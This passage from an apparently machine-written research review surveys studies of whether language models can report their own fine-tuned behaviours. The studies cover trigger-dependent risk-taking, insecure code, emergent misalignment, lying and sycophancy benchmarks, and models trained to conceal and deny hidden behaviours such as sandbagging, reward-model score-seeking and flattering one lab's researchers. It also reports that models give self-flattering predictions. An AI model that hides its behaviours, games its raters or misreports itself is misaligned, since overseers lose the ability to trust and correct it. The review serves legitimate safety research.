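The result is less reliable for behaviour that depends on a trigger. Betley and colleagues also trained models to take risks only when the prompt contained a certain phrase, and these models could to some extent report that they had a trigger. The reproduction did not find this, as the original Gemma claimed to have a trigger at least as often as the versions that had one.

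### One vector behind the choice and the report

Researchers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest adapter that still leads to accurate self-reports. If a weight matrix W turns an input x into an output h, a rank-1 adapter changes the output to

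h = Wx + α(a·x)b

where a and b are lists of numbers that training adjusts, and α is a fixed scale. If W has 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 40 million weights, while the adapter has only 14,000. The adapter can move the output only along the direction b, and a·x determines how far. If a·x hardly varies between inputs, the adapter does the same as adding a single steering vector.

Bozoukov and colleagues used three of Betley's settings, each with a different model: making risky choices, writing insecure code, and playing a game in which the model tries to make the user say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it first. The table shows how often each model's answers about its own behaviour matched what it had learned.

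| What the researchers added | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A rank-1 adapter has only one direction, so it is not very surprising that one vector can replace it. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, because their adapter had rank 64 and could have used 64 directions. They looked at what it added to Gemma's activations on a training question and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the additions lay along one line. The words closest to the vector for safe choices included "cautious" and "lowering",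 but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents risk internally and uses this representation in many tasks, and that fine-tuning pushes the activations towards it. If so, the same push makes a model pick the risky meme and call itself risk-seeking.

But then it is unclear whether the model is describing itself. A push towards risk might make the model more likely to answer "risk" to any question that mentions risk and safety. In the reproduction, removing "you" from the questions did not change the results much, and the vector affected choices and self-descriptions at about the same layers. Cocola (2025) trained a model first towards risky options and then towards safe ones. The model's risk-taking and broader tastes, such as preferring a bustling festival to a quiet read at home, changed together on one of the two datasets, and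 less clearly on the other.

The self-descriptions depend on the state that causes the behaviour, as the reportability test requires. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a similar standard, that a self-report should share computational structure with the decision it describes. It would still be worth asking the fine-tuned model about other people. If it describes strangers as risk-seeking too, fine-tuning has changed its general outlook, and its accurate answer about itself is a side effect of that change.

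Models also show no sign of a general state for describing their own behaviour. When Bozoukov and colleagues trained one copy of a model on risky choices and another on insecure code, the vectors from the two settings were nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. Vectors from one setting produced the expected self-description in the other only 10% to 22% of the time.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) extends the finding to broad misbehaviour. GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as more harmful after training that caused emergent misalignment, and as less harmful after further training reversed it. The same doubt applies, since a model that has taken on a malicious character may just answer as that character would.

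### A ban that models follow but do not list

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. Agarwal had the model write recipes for 900 dishes, automatically replaced the banned ingredients (butter became olive oil, for instance), and fine-tuned some copies on the results. The prompts never mentioned a ban. Other copies learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the fraction of the five ingredients that were missing from a recipe.

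Another version was rewarded for leaving out the five ingredients when asked what it would use itself, and for including them when asked what a chef would use. Agarwal then asked each model four questions about each of 100 new dishes.

| Test | Untrained | Examples | Reward | Split reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out all five when asked what it would use | 4% | 90% | 92% | 3% |
| Includes at least one when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% | 91% |
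| Banned ingredients it names as ones it would avoid, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Names at least one after hearing that training taught it to avoid some | 65% | 19% | 19% | 65% |

The trained models follow the ban but rarely name what it covers. The untrained model had no ban to know about, so the drop from its score of 0.48 is not a loss of self-knowledge. The model with the split reward, which put the banned ingredients in almost everything, scored highest, so the test must partly measure how readily a model mentions these ingredients. A score of five was also impossible for most dishes, because the question covers only ingredients that a traditional chef would put in that dish.

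Agarwal's explanation is that the models learned to suppress certain words regardless of who was cooking. This fits their answers about chefs, who do use garlic and butter. A model that has learned not to write "garlic" will have trouble naming garlic as something it avoids. Training with the reward did more damage than training on the examples, probably because the reward counted only missing ingredients, while the examples were otherwise normal recipes.

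Agarwal also trained probes to predict, from the activations at the end of the prompt, which of the five ingredients would be missing from the recipe. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, only 6.4 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. That guess would be right 77.4% of the time on average (81% for garlic, 73% for butter, 94% for cream, 72% for soy sauce and 67% for sugar), because some ingredients are nearly always present or nearly always absent.

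Nearly all the gain came from soy sauce and sugar, and it may be unrelated to the ban. A Scandinavian salmon dish has no soy sauce anyway, so a probe that detects the cuisine can predict its absence.

The model's own answers predicted its recipes better than the probe did. When the model was asked which ingredients it would personally use, its lists correctly predicted 87.8% of the time whether each banned ingredient would appear in its recipes. Agarwal concludes that the model can access this information when it answers questions, and fails only when it has to list what it avoids.

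A recipe or a list of ingredients can omit garlic without indicating that garlic is forbidden. Agarwal used almost the same question to measure compliance, so the 87.8% mainly shows that the model chooses ingredients consistently in two formats. It is weak evidence that the model can describe a rule.

The numbers also conflict. Garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes that Agarwal used for the probe and the self-reports, so at most 19% could have omitted all five banned ingredients. The trained models, however, left out all five for about 90% of dishes. The 83.8% and 87.8% figures therefore seem to come from recipes written by a model that was not following the ban, perhaps the untrained one. If so, they do not show whether the trained models had access to the ban.

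### Predicting oneself and predicting AI in general

A model can describe its own behaviour correctly just by knowing how AI models usually behave. To show that it knows something about itself in particular, it has to describe its behaviour more accurately than an outsider with the same information can.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes two tests of whether models can report on their own behaviour, with different results. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour, and its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

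Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a broader test with nine evaluations and 12 model entries. Six entries were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off.

Each evaluation covers a range of situations, which for sycophancy are academic subjects. The researchers measure how often a model abandons a correct answer in each subject when the user objects. The model then predicts its own rate for each subject, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. When Llama 3.3 70B had only a description of the test, it predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions did not identify the subjects where it gives in most.

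When models predicted their own behaviour from a description, their predictions had an average correlation of +0.04 with actual behaviour across the nine evaluations. The correlation was +0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, and +0.28 when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same thing about "capable AI agents in general". The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the last two figures (self minus general) runs from −0.10 to +0.03, so asking a model about itself adds little at best.

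The table shows how well three kinds of prediction correlated with a model's behaviour when the models saw the exact questions. The last column uses the average of the other models' predictions about themselves.

| Evaluation | The model on itself | The model on AI in general | Other models on themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.17 |
| Misuse under pressure | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.28 |
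| Sycophancy | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.43 |
| Breaking policies as an agent, first test | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.24 |
| Breaking policies as an agent, second test | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.21 |
| All nine | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The +0.35 is slightly unfair to the models, because averaging many answers removes noise. In a comparison of single models' answers, which avoids this problem, a model's predictions correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour.

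These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since there would then be nothing specific for each to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the variation in a model's behaviour is its own:

share = 1 − (r/c)²

r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. The estimate was about 0.04 for academic ability, where most models do worse on the same subjects, and reached about 0.97 in the tests of whether agents break policies. In those two tests, models predicted themselves better than they predicted AI in general. But other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour about as well as its own answers did, or better, so the advantage is unlikely to come from self-knowledge.

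On MASK, which tests honesty, a model's behaviour had a correlation of +0.73 with the average measured behaviour of other models, but only +0.20 with the model's own prediction. Looking at where similar models lie is therefore a better first step than asking a model in which situations it will lie.

Asking about the model itself did consistently make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rate to be 0.15 lower than the rate for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.09 for models given the exact questions. On academic ability, where a high rate is good, models estimated their own rate to be higher than the general one.

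The frontier models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at describing themselves, although the results don't rule out a modest improvement, and newer models have since come out. Fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour improved some of their predictions but also changed how they behaved, so they were partly describing their behaviour before fine-tuning.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found that models mispredict their own behaviour even on simple questions about single prompts. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a mathematics problem. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine trials out of ten and Gemini did so in all ten. Both models answered no when asked whether the added statement would change their answer. Training improved such predictions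 in three families of open models, but apparently not by giving them special access to their own decisions. The researchers also note that people's predictions of their own behaviour are systematically biased.

### What people do and what they say about it

People often name the wrong signs when they say what gives away a liar. Their judgements rely mostly on signs that have some validity, but they do badly because those signs are weak. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) tried to observe this knowledge in use in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*.

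Each participant received a short personal story, true or invented, that an automatic lie detector had classified correctly. They had to rewrite it to change the detector's verdict while keeping the meaning. They had up to ten attempts and saw the detector's verdict and confidence after each. Llama 3.3 70B did the same task. After exclusions, the researchers analysed 223 people's attempts and 278 of Llama's.

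People made true stories look deceptive 52.2% of the time and invented ones look true 52.7% of the time. Llama managed 4.2% and 90.6%.

Psychologists expect accounts of real events to contain more sensory detail and context, and fewer words about thinking, than invented accounts. Pfründer and colleagues combined these features into an index. People raised the index by 0.81 on average when making an invented story sound true, and lowered it by 2.96 when making a true story sound deceptive. Llama raised it in both cases, by 2.26 and 2.57 respectively.

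The researchers conclude that people have a working model of deception that they cannot articulate. The evidence that people use valid signs is fairly good, though it comes from one detector, which also gave the participants feedback. The evidence that they cannot articulate those signs comes mainly from earlier studies, and some people can evidently describe part of what they are doing. When Pfründer and colleagues asked participants about their strategy, 30.8% of the successful ones mentioned changing details, compared with 12.3% of the unsuccessful ones. One explained that they had removed specifics so that the story would seem detached from a memory.

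Conversely, Llama can use the word "deceptive" fluently, but it could not make a story sound deceptive. This result concerns the style of invented stories, so it is not evidence about whether Llama registers its own lies.

### Four explanations for a failed report

A model that follows a pattern without reporting it may lack a concept that the report requires. It may have the concept but lack access to the state that produces the behaviour, so that the state does not influence its answers about the behaviour. It may have access but not have learned to report the behaviour, because its training never paired such questions with such answers. Or training may have taught it to deny the behaviour. A failed report on its own leaves all four explanations open. If the model reports the behaviour accurately, and the report depends on the state that produces the behaviour, then none of the four applies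 to that behaviour.

#### No concept

Gemma's answers about risk show that it had the concept it needed. Blandfort and Pawar's models almost certainly had concepts of sycophancy and misuse, since they predicted both moderately well for AI agents in general.

Llama has a concept of garlic, but English has no word for the set of banned ingredients (garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar), and Llama may have had no single concept that covers them. If Wang and colleagues' hypothesis is right, this could explain why the ban was harder to report than a taste for risk, because training would have had no existing representation to push the model towards. Agarwal's experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from the possibility that training suppressed the banned words themselves. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing a ban on all dairy products with a ban on an arbitrary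 set of foods, and letting the models answer with letters so that they never have to write a banned word.

#### No access

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence on access. They fine-tuned nearly 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter that makes each version describe its own behaviour when asked. The adapter is the same for every version, so differences between the descriptions must come from the versions.

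With the adapter, 50 of 56 other models correctly described their hidden behaviours at least once, although their developers had trained them not to confess. This result shows that those 50 models had both the concept and the information. It does not prove that they could access the information beforehand, because the adapter may have created the connection between the behaviour and the answer. Some descriptions were also false alarms. Models that did not deliberately underperform on tests claimed to do so in 15.8% of answers, compared with 33.0% for two models that did.

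Another model had learned 52 habits that all served one hidden aim, getting high scores from the system that rated its answers. With the adapter, it admitted 16 of the habits, up from two, but it never stated the aim. This may be because Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter to report one behaviour per model. Even so, a model that can report many instances of a pattern may be unable to say what they have in common.

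A model's access to its own behaviour may also depend on when someone asks about it. If a model takes risks only after a trigger phrase, the state behind its risky choices is presumably inactive when a question omits the phrase, which could explain why Gemma did not report its trigger. But some answers given with the adapter did reveal a hidden conditional behaviour, which was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally.

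Blandfort and Pawar propose a more general obstacle. A model may represent its answer to one prompt while processing that prompt, but how often it behaves a certain way across many situations exists only as a tendency in the weights, so there may be no internal state on which to base a report. Shenoy and colleagues' results show that training can enable models to report some broad tendencies. However, those were strong tendencies that researchers had deliberately trained into the models, while Blandfort and Pawar were asking about ordinary variations in a model's behaviour.

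A model's report can also draw directly on its internal state. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Lindsey in which researchers added the activation pattern for a concept such as writing in capitals while the model handled a simple query. When asked whether it noticed anything unusual, the model sensibly described the added concept in at least some trials. The model therefore has some access to its activations, but a model that can detect a strong artificial signal may still fail to detect the state behind its own lies.

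#### No habit of reporting

Agarwal tested this explanation by adding 20 examples to the 900 recipes. In these examples, the model answered questions about itself by listing all five banned ingredients. The average number of ingredients it named as avoided stayed at 0.16. But when a prompt mentioned its training, the added examples raised the share of answers that named at least one banned ingredient from 19% to 43%. Twenty examples are very few against 900 recipes that taught the model not to use those words. The experiment therefore shows that a little practice is not enough, but it does not rule out lack of practice as a cause.

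Shenoy and colleagues tested three sizes of the model Qwen3. Without an adapter, fewer than 10% of answers described the trained behaviour correctly at every size. With an adapter, the figure rose from 37.7% for the smallest model to 77.3% for the largest. This could happen if the models mainly lacked practice at describing their behaviour, but also if the adapter gave them access they did not have before.

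#### A learned denial

The developers of the 56 models with hidden behaviours trained them to deny what they do. Ordinary chat models may have learned similar denials. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* explains that the researchers asked Gemma about risk without the usual chat format because models tend to reply in that format that they are language models and have no personality. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reviews studies showing that models learn to deny having experiences, and that safety training also makes them less willing to attribute minds to animals. A habit of denying experiences could spread to questions about behaviour.

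Blandfort and Pawar found a similar pattern for misuse. Models gave constant denials when asked about any named model, but when asked the same questions about AI agents in general, they gave answers that varied with the situation and predicted behaviour fairly well. The models had relevant knowledge that they did not express when the question named a model. This knowledge was about AI models in general, so the denials did not conceal any special insight the models had into themselves.

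Blandfort and Pawar also tried a list experiment, a survey method in which the respondent says only how many statements on a list are true and so never admits to a particular one. It revealed no extra knowledge where direct questions had failed. This counts against deliberate concealment as the main explanation, although they accept that their tests cannot fully distinguish concealment from ignorance.

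A commenter on the Gemma reproduction suggested that the training may have accidentally taught the model to deny having a trigger. The researchers had trained Gemma to act safely whenever the trigger was absent, and having a hidden trigger sounds unsafe. When they instead trained it to behave normally without the trigger, it still reported having one no more often than the original model did, so safety training alone does not explain the failure.
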